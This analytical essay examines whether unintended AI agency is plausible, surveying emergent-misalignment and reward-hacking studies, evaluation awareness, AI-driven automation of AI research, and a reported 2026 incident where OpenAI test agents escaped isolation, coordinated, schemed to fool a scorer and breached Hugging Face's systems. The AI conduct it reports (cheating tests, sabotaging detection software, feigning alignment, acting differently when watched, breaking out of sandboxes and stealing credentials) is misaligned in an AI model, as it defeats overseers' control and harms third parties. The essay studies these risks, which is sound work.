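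Later studies supported this more modest reading. In March 2025 Zichen Liu and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's base model, before any reinforcement learning, already wrote passages of self-correction. A month later Yang Yue and colleagues found that several base models, when allowed hundreds of attempts at each problem, solved at least as many problems as the versions that had gone through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning seems to have made a rare behaviour reliable. But nobody had programmed self-correction into the base model either, so it still wasn't a product of design.

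R1-Zero is only mild evidence against the no-accident conclusion, because DeepSeek was aiming for better reasoning. It is stronger evidence about effort. DeepSeek put the computing cost of this stage at about $294,000 for R1-Zero and its successor R1 together, on top of roughly $5.6 million for the final training of the base model. Neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments. Even so, once the base model existed, raising its score on a hard examination by 62 percentage points took little new labour.

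### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had argued about unplanned abilities before. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small language models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness often came from how researchers had scored the tests.

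Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts only if all of them are right. A model that gets each digit right with probability p scores p¹⁰. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Partial credit for each digit would show smooth progress.

Schaeffer's point has held up for many of the tasks, and few researchers now treat a sudden jump on a graph as a sign that something mysterious has happened inside a model. Forecasting when a model will become good enough at a particular job is still hard, and for someone who needs the whole number to be right, the jump is real even if accuracy on individual digits had been improving gradually. The two sides disagreed about how predictable abilities are, but neither claimed that engineers had put the arithmetic in.

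### Malicious answers after lessons in bad code

An AI system is misaligned when it acts on aims that its developers did not intend. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues produced misalignment in a way that surprised most researchers in the field. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. They then asked the model about subjects other than programming. On a selected set of questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. So the flaws in the code weren't enough to cause the change, and it seems to have mattered that the answers tricked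 the person asking.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions for each subject and used a model to help write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on correct advice did no harm, but both kinds of wrong advice made the model broadly malicious, and the subtle kind was slightly worse. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and running a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on another model, o3-mini, whose written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

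To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognizable kind of text. Among 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly controlled the malicious answers. The most powerful was associated with toxic characters. Amplifying it made the ordinary model malicious, and suppressing it in the damaged models removed most of the malice.

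The character seems to have been in the model all along. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies it in models before any harmful fine-tuning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for its source. By amplifying single features, they made four openly available models malicious in up to 62% of answers. They then searched a million web pages for text that activated the same features and found stories about villains and domination. The effect also varies by question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would bring out the worst answers.

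A defender of the effort argument can fairly object that the experimenters supplied harmful data on purpose. When Wang and colleagues used data that people had written naturally, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to realign a model that insecure code had made misaligned. A chatbot that recommends robbing banks is also very different from a machine that plans a robbery.

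These are good reasons not to be very frightened by the result. But the experimenters trained for insecure code and got a model that was hostile in general, even though they had included nothing about ruling the world. The claim that a hostile character has to be programmed in is false for these models.

### Learning to cheat

Careful developers can avoid deliberately bad data more easily than they can avoid tests with loopholes. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not want, such as by writing a program that shuts itself down before the tests can run, so that no test fails. DeepSeek's researchers encountered reward hacking when they used a second model to judge answers, and they limited rewards based on those judgments to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

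A small share of cheating examples in the training data can teach a model to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) built number puzzles in which they could check separately whether an answer passed the tests and whether it was mathematically correct. Models learned to cheat when only 1% of their fine-tuning examples contained cheating. Reinforcement learning then made the cheating more frequent and spread it to other kinds of task. A company that fine-tunes on another model's answers, as many do, could easily include that much cheating by mistake.

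In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether such cheating leads to anything worse. They gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from the company's production training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. As the model began to cheat regularly, its behaviour also got worse on tests unrelated to passing programming exercises. It cooperated with malicious users and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the software in 12% of trials.

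Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the basic experiment outside Anthropic with an openly available model. They used 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution could not pass, and told the model about possible cheats. Over five runs, misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, or in a control version with the loopholes closed.

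Both teams found a remedy, which was to describe cheating as acceptable in the instructions during training. The model still cheated but mostly stayed well behaved elsewhere, presumably because cheating with permission isn't a sign of bad character. Another group that repeated the work found no measurable benefit from such instructions, so the remedy may depend on the model or the set-up.

Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same idea in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents explaining that reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model passed every check they made. It spoke well of reward hacking when asked, applied the idea to related questions and kept to it under hostile argument. But after reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Across runs, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55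 on their combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

Brooks expected builders to add controls when they met uppity robots. In this case the builders knew about the problem and designed and tested a control, but it made the problem worse. A developer who ran only the checks would have been satisfied with the control.

The rates in these studies don't carry over to ordinary products, because the researchers chose tasks with loopholes and told the models about them. When Wang and colleagues looked at reward hacking on real coding tasks, they found no broad misalignment, though deception and sabotage of oversight did increase. The studies are still an answer to the defender's best point, that accidents break things and do not add functions. Cheating is a working skill that the model acquired because it earned points, much as animals acquired useful habits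 that nobody had planned.

### Models that mention the test

Developers rely on tests to notice unwanted behaviour, and a test is less informative if the model behaves differently when it seems to be being tested. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had increased on some tests during the training of OpenAI's o3. The increase came during reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. On tests of whether the model would misbehave if it had the chance, the share of samples in which its written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had included no tests of that kind. On ordinary tests of ability the share stayed at zero.

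Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya followed this up in a March 2026 post for OpenAI on a wider habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how somebody outside the task will score or watch the result. Metagaming rose on tests of both ability and behaviour, even where the model's reasoning had not grown longer. In one test, the instructions told the model that a high score would stop its release, and its references to being tested became more frequent. They did not become more frequent in a variant where a low score would stop the release, so the increase was more than a general habit of talking about tests. A related post, *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, describes a model that came to put hints about what earned a reward ahead of direct instructions.

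Nobody at OpenAI asked for any of this. A plausible reason training produced it is that models tend to score better when they take account of how their work will be graded.

Some of the other findings are reassuring. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign of the villainous character from the fine-tuning experiments, and only about 0.03% of replies in a sample of everyday ChatGPT use showed metagaming. But in many behavioural tests, the model took misaligned actions about as often as before, or more often. Later safety training cut metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% in one test, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in another. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model in the first test had stopped metagaming or had only stopped showing it in its written reasoning.

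Results from open models give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at successive stages of training. The share of outputs with any sign of evaluation awareness rose from 0.9% in the base model to 6.1% at the end of training. But nearly all of the signs at the end were weak or ambiguous, and clear cases fell from about 0.5% to 0.1%. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, compared two versions of the same model that differed only in that one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The extra training roughly doubled how often the model mentioned a test.

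Bharadwaj and Kirk also cite earlier work in which models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often when their answers mentioned a possible test than when they didn't, so the tests made the models look safer than they were. Brooks's confidence that builders will catch bad traits early depends on tests like these.

### The human work that remains

A defender of the argument can correctly reply that all these systems depend on a vast amount of human labour. At about three quarters of a word per token, DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens come to some 11 trillion words. Someone who wrote a thousand words a day, 333 days a year, would need 33 million years to produce them, about 11,000 times Turing's 3,000 programmer-years.

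But people have already done this work, and the next developer can reuse it with almost no effort, so it adds little to the work that remains. Nearly all of them also did it for other reasons. People who wrote villain stories on the web were not trying to build an AI system, but their work helped produce one that can play a villain. The fifth premise of the effort argument was that nobody supplies that much effort without intending the result, but millions of people did so here.

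Companies also pay for a lot of work directly. For the finished R1, as opposed to R1-Zero, DeepSeek employed human annotators to rewrite samples of the model's reasoning in a natural style and to check the text other models produced from those samples. It also assembled 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe. Mercor, an American company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and mark tasks for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it was paying its more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on training environments, which are simulated workplaces and programs where an agent can practise.

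These sums support the effort argument's first premise, since progress still takes skilled people. But they are small beside the tens of billions that a leading company now spends on compute, and software has taken over part of this work. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on roughly 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning samples that an earlier version of the model wrote and that programs or other models filtered. In December 2025, DeepSeek described more than 1,800 training environments and 85,000 tasks for its model V3.2, many of which software had generated.

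The environments also matter because developers build them to train agency. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, and DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the next version would probably fix this, since it is "not hard to build an RL environment" for using tools. Developers who want a system to work alone for hours give it long tasks and reward it for finishing them. Today's agents are therefore autonomous by design, and none of the experiments described here produced an agent from a system that nobody meant to act as one. Grace's test, whether training has ever produced an agent unexpectedly, still favours the defender on this evidence. Training has unexpectedly produced conduct such as cheating, sabotage and attention to the examiner, but in models that their developers were already training to act.

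## How much of the research AI now does

The effort argument's fourth premise is that humans must supply the effort. That is no longer safe to assume, because AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If models do most of the research, an engineer's memory of how long past advances took is a poor guide to how long the next ones will take. It is hard to find out how much of the research models do, because the companies hold most of the evidence and do most of the measuring.

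### What the companies count

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The figure counts lines that went into production and that Anthropic could trace to Claude. People probably typed less than 20%, because Anthropic's records have gaps and older automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. The figure doesn't measure who decided what the programs should do.

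In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without regard to quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI when they used Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model then in use internally. Anthropic suspected that the true gain was somewhat smaller.

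Automating most of a job may not speed up the whole job very much. Suppose AI does a share p of the work s times as fast as before and people do the rest at their old speed. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 80% of a job and does that share 10 times as fast, the whole job goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the job would go only five times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic already faces this problem, since its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. Writing code is also just one part of a researcher's job, so writing 80% of the code may be much less than 80% of the work.

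In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company collected about 15,000 research tasks from its work records and internal messages for July and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model then rated how automated they were.

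The ratings use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

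The sharp boundary between the levels may exaggerate the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. If staff gradually give an agent less direction, a task isn't counted until it reaches AL4, and then it counts in full. A bigger weakness is that one Claude model rated how much another had contributed, and the published figures don't include a check by outsiders.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI judged from its own measurements that it had reached this goal. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work.

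As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, that number measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours repeating a failed experiment still adds a day to it. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

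Anthropic's staff records for the same period show that agents still depend on people. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a study Anthropic published in October. By August, employees' agents were running for six times as many hours as the employees worked, but the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for someone to reply. Setting up and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced would have taken more than half the working week, according to iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026).

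The same study found that beginners fell from 27% of Anthropic's new technical staff in January 2025 to 9% in June 2026, while the technical teams kept growing. Anthropic would not be hiring more people if it could do without them. It appears to want fewer people who carry out instructions and more who can decide what the instructions should be, though AI may not be the only cause of this shift, since the company was changing in many other ways at the same time.

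### Tests by outsiders

METR, a non-profit organization in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known independent measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to agents. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, b determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which that chance is one half.

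In Anthropic's summary of METR's results, the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for a model released a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. It has recently doubled about every four months. The 12 hours is how long the tasks take a person, and agents often finish much sooner. A model with a 12-hour horizon may still be unreliable. If b is 0.8, it succeeds four times out of five only on tasks that take a person about two hours.

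METR can no longer measure the strongest models well. Its estimate for Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours because it has too few longer tasks, so results on a handful of them can change the estimate a lot. In Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, Joel Becker of METR said of the Opus 4.6 estimate, "We're increasingly nervous about the measurements that we're putting out there". This uncertainty doesn't help a sceptic much, because it comes from models completing nearly all of METR's tasks.

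METR's experiments on human productivity gave far less impressive results. In 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. Beforehand they expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

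METR reported on a second trial in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now finished tasks about 18% sooner with AI, and new recruits about 4% sooner, but the margins of error for both groups included no effect. Many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most, so METR thought the trial probably underestimated the benefit and decided to redesign it.

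These trials tested older models than AI companies use now, so they are weak evidence about how much time AI saves today. They are better evidence that people cannot judge by feel how much time AI saves them. METR raised this problem with self-estimates in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a comment on one of Anthropic's risk reports. The problem also applies to the March poll in which staff said they were four times as productive.

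*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet published, so the agents could not have found the answers online. For each question, the agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The two papers' authors, who had worked on the same questions for months, graded the results.

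The agents did all the engineering without help, but they made no substantial progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both results. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and Kirgis and colleagues got a similar outcome when they repeated one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may prefer their own approach. Even so, this is the closest anyone outside the AI companies has come to testing whether agents can replace the researcher as well as the programmer.

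Anthropic got a much better result in April 2026, when it asked a group of Claude agents to study how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in compute. But their method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models.

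People gave the agents in Anthropic's experiment a number to improve, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. Anthropic found a similar pattern when it asked models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold the following April. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Current agents seem to do very well at research that a program can score, but much less well when a person has to judge whether the result is interesting or even true.

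Anthropic has also tried to measure judgment directly. It selected 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of the previous November. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judging model preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is encouraging for those who expect AI to acquire judgment, but the experiment does not show that models already choose research directions better than people do.

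### From code to finished software

More code is useful only if it leads to better products. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but their software releases by only 30%, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*. Downloads did not rise to match. Somebody still has to choose what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. Amdahl's law could explain this gap, although programmers may also be writing code nobody needed.

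The conversion of Bun shows how much AI agents can do when these other jobs are already finished. Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript, and Anthropic bought the company behind it in December 2025. In 2026, AI agents supervised by one engineer translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. A programmer who translated 100 lines every working day would need more than twenty years.

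The agents drew on much more human effort than those 11 days. Bun's developers had spent years deciding what the program should do, and the old code recorded their decisions exactly. They had also built a large collection of tests that could show whether the new version behaved like the old one. Other people had designed the new language and written its compiler, which translates code for the machine and rejects many kinds of mistake. The engineer therefore only had to supervise a job whose right answer was already known.

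Bun is strong evidence that a large piece of software can be produced without a large amount of new labour. It is much weaker evidence about the advances that may still separate current systems from more autonomous ones, because those advances have no old version to translate and no existing tests that would confirm success.

### Whether Anthropic's progress has doubled

The best evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research would be faster progress in AI itself. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarizes a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

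A team from METR then spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining the question at Anthropic. Anthropic gave the team data on training compute, staffing and the scores of unreleased models, and the team interviewed about 15 employees. In November the team published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main finding was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

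The finding rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had suggested that explanation in May, when the main evidence was Mythos, whose abilities might have come from an unusually large training run.

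METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, instead of 1.9 times, so AI makes its progress about 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic's statement in August and METR's finding in November are therefore compatible, because Anthropic compared its research with what it would achieve now without AI, while METR compared it with the past.

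METR's estimate depends heavily on its method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. This helps explain why Epoch AI's index shows a steady rise since 2024 in the best public score across all companies. Anthropic may have sped up partly by overtaking its competitors, and some of its fastest progress is in models that nobody outside the company has used.

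Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further doubts that METR raised about its own figure. Progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make any later rate look fast. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, on which agents do best. In informal Slack polls, the company's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls little weight because employees had answered quickly and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

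Faster AI progress would not by itself show that AI was doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which human researchers came up with. METR's claim that AI now causes most of the acceleration at Anthropic is therefore the most important part of its assessment. It is also the hardest to check, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including METR's reasons for this claim.

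Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts by saying the details could show competitors how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he also promised that the company would publish its own analysis. His reason is plausible, but outsiders still have to take METR's word for the conclusion. METR deserves some trust here because its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

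### When each improvement speeds up the next

If AI does the research that improves AI, each improvement might speed up the next. Better AI can do more research, but each further improvement also takes more research to find. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

Bloom and colleagues' equation can describe this race if A is the level of AI software, measured by how much a given amount of compute can achieve. As before, S is the number of researchers and β shows how quickly research gets harder. A new symbol, λ, measures how much extra researchers help:

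growth rate of A = α · A^(−β) · S^λ

If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. If λ is 0.8, they produce only about 1.74 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI research, so S rises in proportion to A. Combining the constants into k gives

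growth rate of A = k · A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^(λ−β) and divides the time to the next doubling by the same factor. Doublings therefore get faster if λ is greater than β and slower if it is less. The table uses λ = 0.8 and assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| β | Change in the time per doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 24% shorter each time | about 3.9 years |
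| 0.8 | none | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 32% longer each time | about 47 years |

With β at 0.4, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in just over four years. That is impossible, so the equation must stop being accurate at some point, perhaps when software approaches the limit of what its chips can do. A field might go through several very fast doublings before then, or hardly any.

Nobody has measured λ and β separately for AI with any precision, but a forecaster needs only their ratio. When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. The condition for speeding up is therefore met if software improved faster than research effort grew. If effort tripled every year, published estimates of algorithmic efficiency imply a ratio between about 0.4 and 3.7.

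In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organization, used a central value of 1.2 for this ratio, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Values in that range are consistent with either an explosion or a gradual slowdown, so the equation cannot yet predict which to expect.

It also leaves out the compute that experiments need. If this compute matters as much as labour and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, multiplying the AI researchers by four only doubles the research they can do on the same chips. The effective value of λ is then 0.4 instead of 0.8, and in the table's first row each doubling takes as long as the last. Better software could offset some of this if it reduced the compute needed for experiments.

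Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's finding to estimate how much labour AI must be adding. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. If training compute and better software normally each contribute half of AI progress, and compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

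If labour and experiments also carry equal weight, labour must rise by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the labour required keeps growing. Cotra's guess for October 2026 is about ten times, close to the 12 times that employees reported on Slack. But she is very uncertain about her guess, and the polls are too unreliable to confirm it.

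METR's finding is hard to reconcile with the view that AI labour adds almost nothing without more experiments. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could not quite double the output of software research. If METR is right about the doubling and its cause, the shortage of experiments is not yet that severe. It could become that severe once agents have made the improvements that take little compute to test.

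### Whether self-improvement has begun

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He and other AI developers use the term to mean AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI. Some reserve it for a system that designs its own successor with no human help, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have. Both companies' reports fit the weaker meaning, in which AI does a growing part of the work.

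*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes similarly mixed messages from OpenAI. The company reported that agents were speeding up its research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of the dangers and hoped that the industry would slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both have reasons to exaggerate, since investors pay for rapid progress and Anthropic was preparing to go public. But it would be odd for a company to invent the need for a slowdown that could cost it money, and METR's assessment now supports part of their claims.

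The writer Ramez Naam disagreed in a September essay, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* By his reading, models' results on real research tasks at OpenAI had stayed flat. If agents write more code but do no better at the research, it is unclear what the extra code contributes. The strongest evidence against Naam is METR's figures for unreleased models, which METR published after he wrote the essay. METR's assessment does not address Cunningham and colleagues' separate reason for caution, that a shortage of chips could hold back AI researchers no matter how many there are.

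Anthropic answers the point about research judgment by arguing that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. It says most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the kind of work Claude does well. This is in some tension with the evidence that a few ideas, such as the Transformer, brought much of the past gain in efficiency. Both could be true if such ideas arrive years apart and routine work fills the time between them. In that case, automation could make progress much faster over the next few years without making the next big idea arrive any sooner.

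METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the Washington policy institute IFP, similarly concludes that the evidence as a whole gives good support for rapid automation of the research, but that much less is understood about how far this will speed up AI.

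The effort argument assumes that humans must supply the effort. That is no longer true of most of the programming at the leading companies, though it is still largely true of choosing what to study and judging the results. Even if nobody automates the rest, this weakens the conclusion that autonomous AI is far off. In the invented field of 100,000 researchers, growing at 22% a year with 10 million researcher-years still to do, the wait would fall from about 15 years to about five and a half if AI made each researcher ten times as productive. The wait would hardly change if only human judgment could supply the missing step.

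Automation also affects the conclusion that autonomous AI won't arise by accident, because people who hand a task to an agent may not know in detail how the agent did it. Engineers who do all the work by hand at least know what they have written, though not everything it will do. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passed about 50 of them to people.

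## Unintended actions by AI agents in tests and in use

A program doesn't have to be intelligent to get out of its author's control. In October 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, began writing one that would copy itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He released it on 2 November, hoping it would spread slowly and go unnoticed. The program checked whether a machine already had a copy, but an administrator could have faked the answer, so Morris had it install itself anyway one time in seven. This was far too often, and copies piled up until computers at universities and military sites stopped working. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for killing the worm, but the network was too clogged to deliver them in time. The commonly cited figure of 6,000 infected machines, about a tenth of the internet, began as a guess.

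So in a month, one student produced software that did a lot of unwanted damage by itself. Nobody would expect that from Brooks's image of a 747 in a backyard. But Morris did intend the worm to spread without him. He misjudged its speed, much as the designers of Castle Bravo misjudged the yield. The worm also followed fixed rules, whereas an AI agent chooses its own steps and can surprise its developers in more ways.

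### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but the company did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI admitted its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Two accounts from August supply most of the facts. OpenAI wrote one, with help from outside security advisers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after six days at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another organization that studies AI safety.

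About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Its developers had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the most the models could do.

Each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a test in which it must use one specified weakness in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. The instructions ruled out every other method. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. In OpenAI's own trials, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken in the specified way.

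OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to isolate from one another and from the internet. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task noticed that others were using the same internal store of software packages and left a request for help there. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent with a large budget assigned work to hundreds of others.

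The agents quickly worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. They put enormous effort into finding ways to fool this scorer, and some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

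They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of the company's production systems, took passwords and keys, and copied four private collections of code. About 700 agents took part. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

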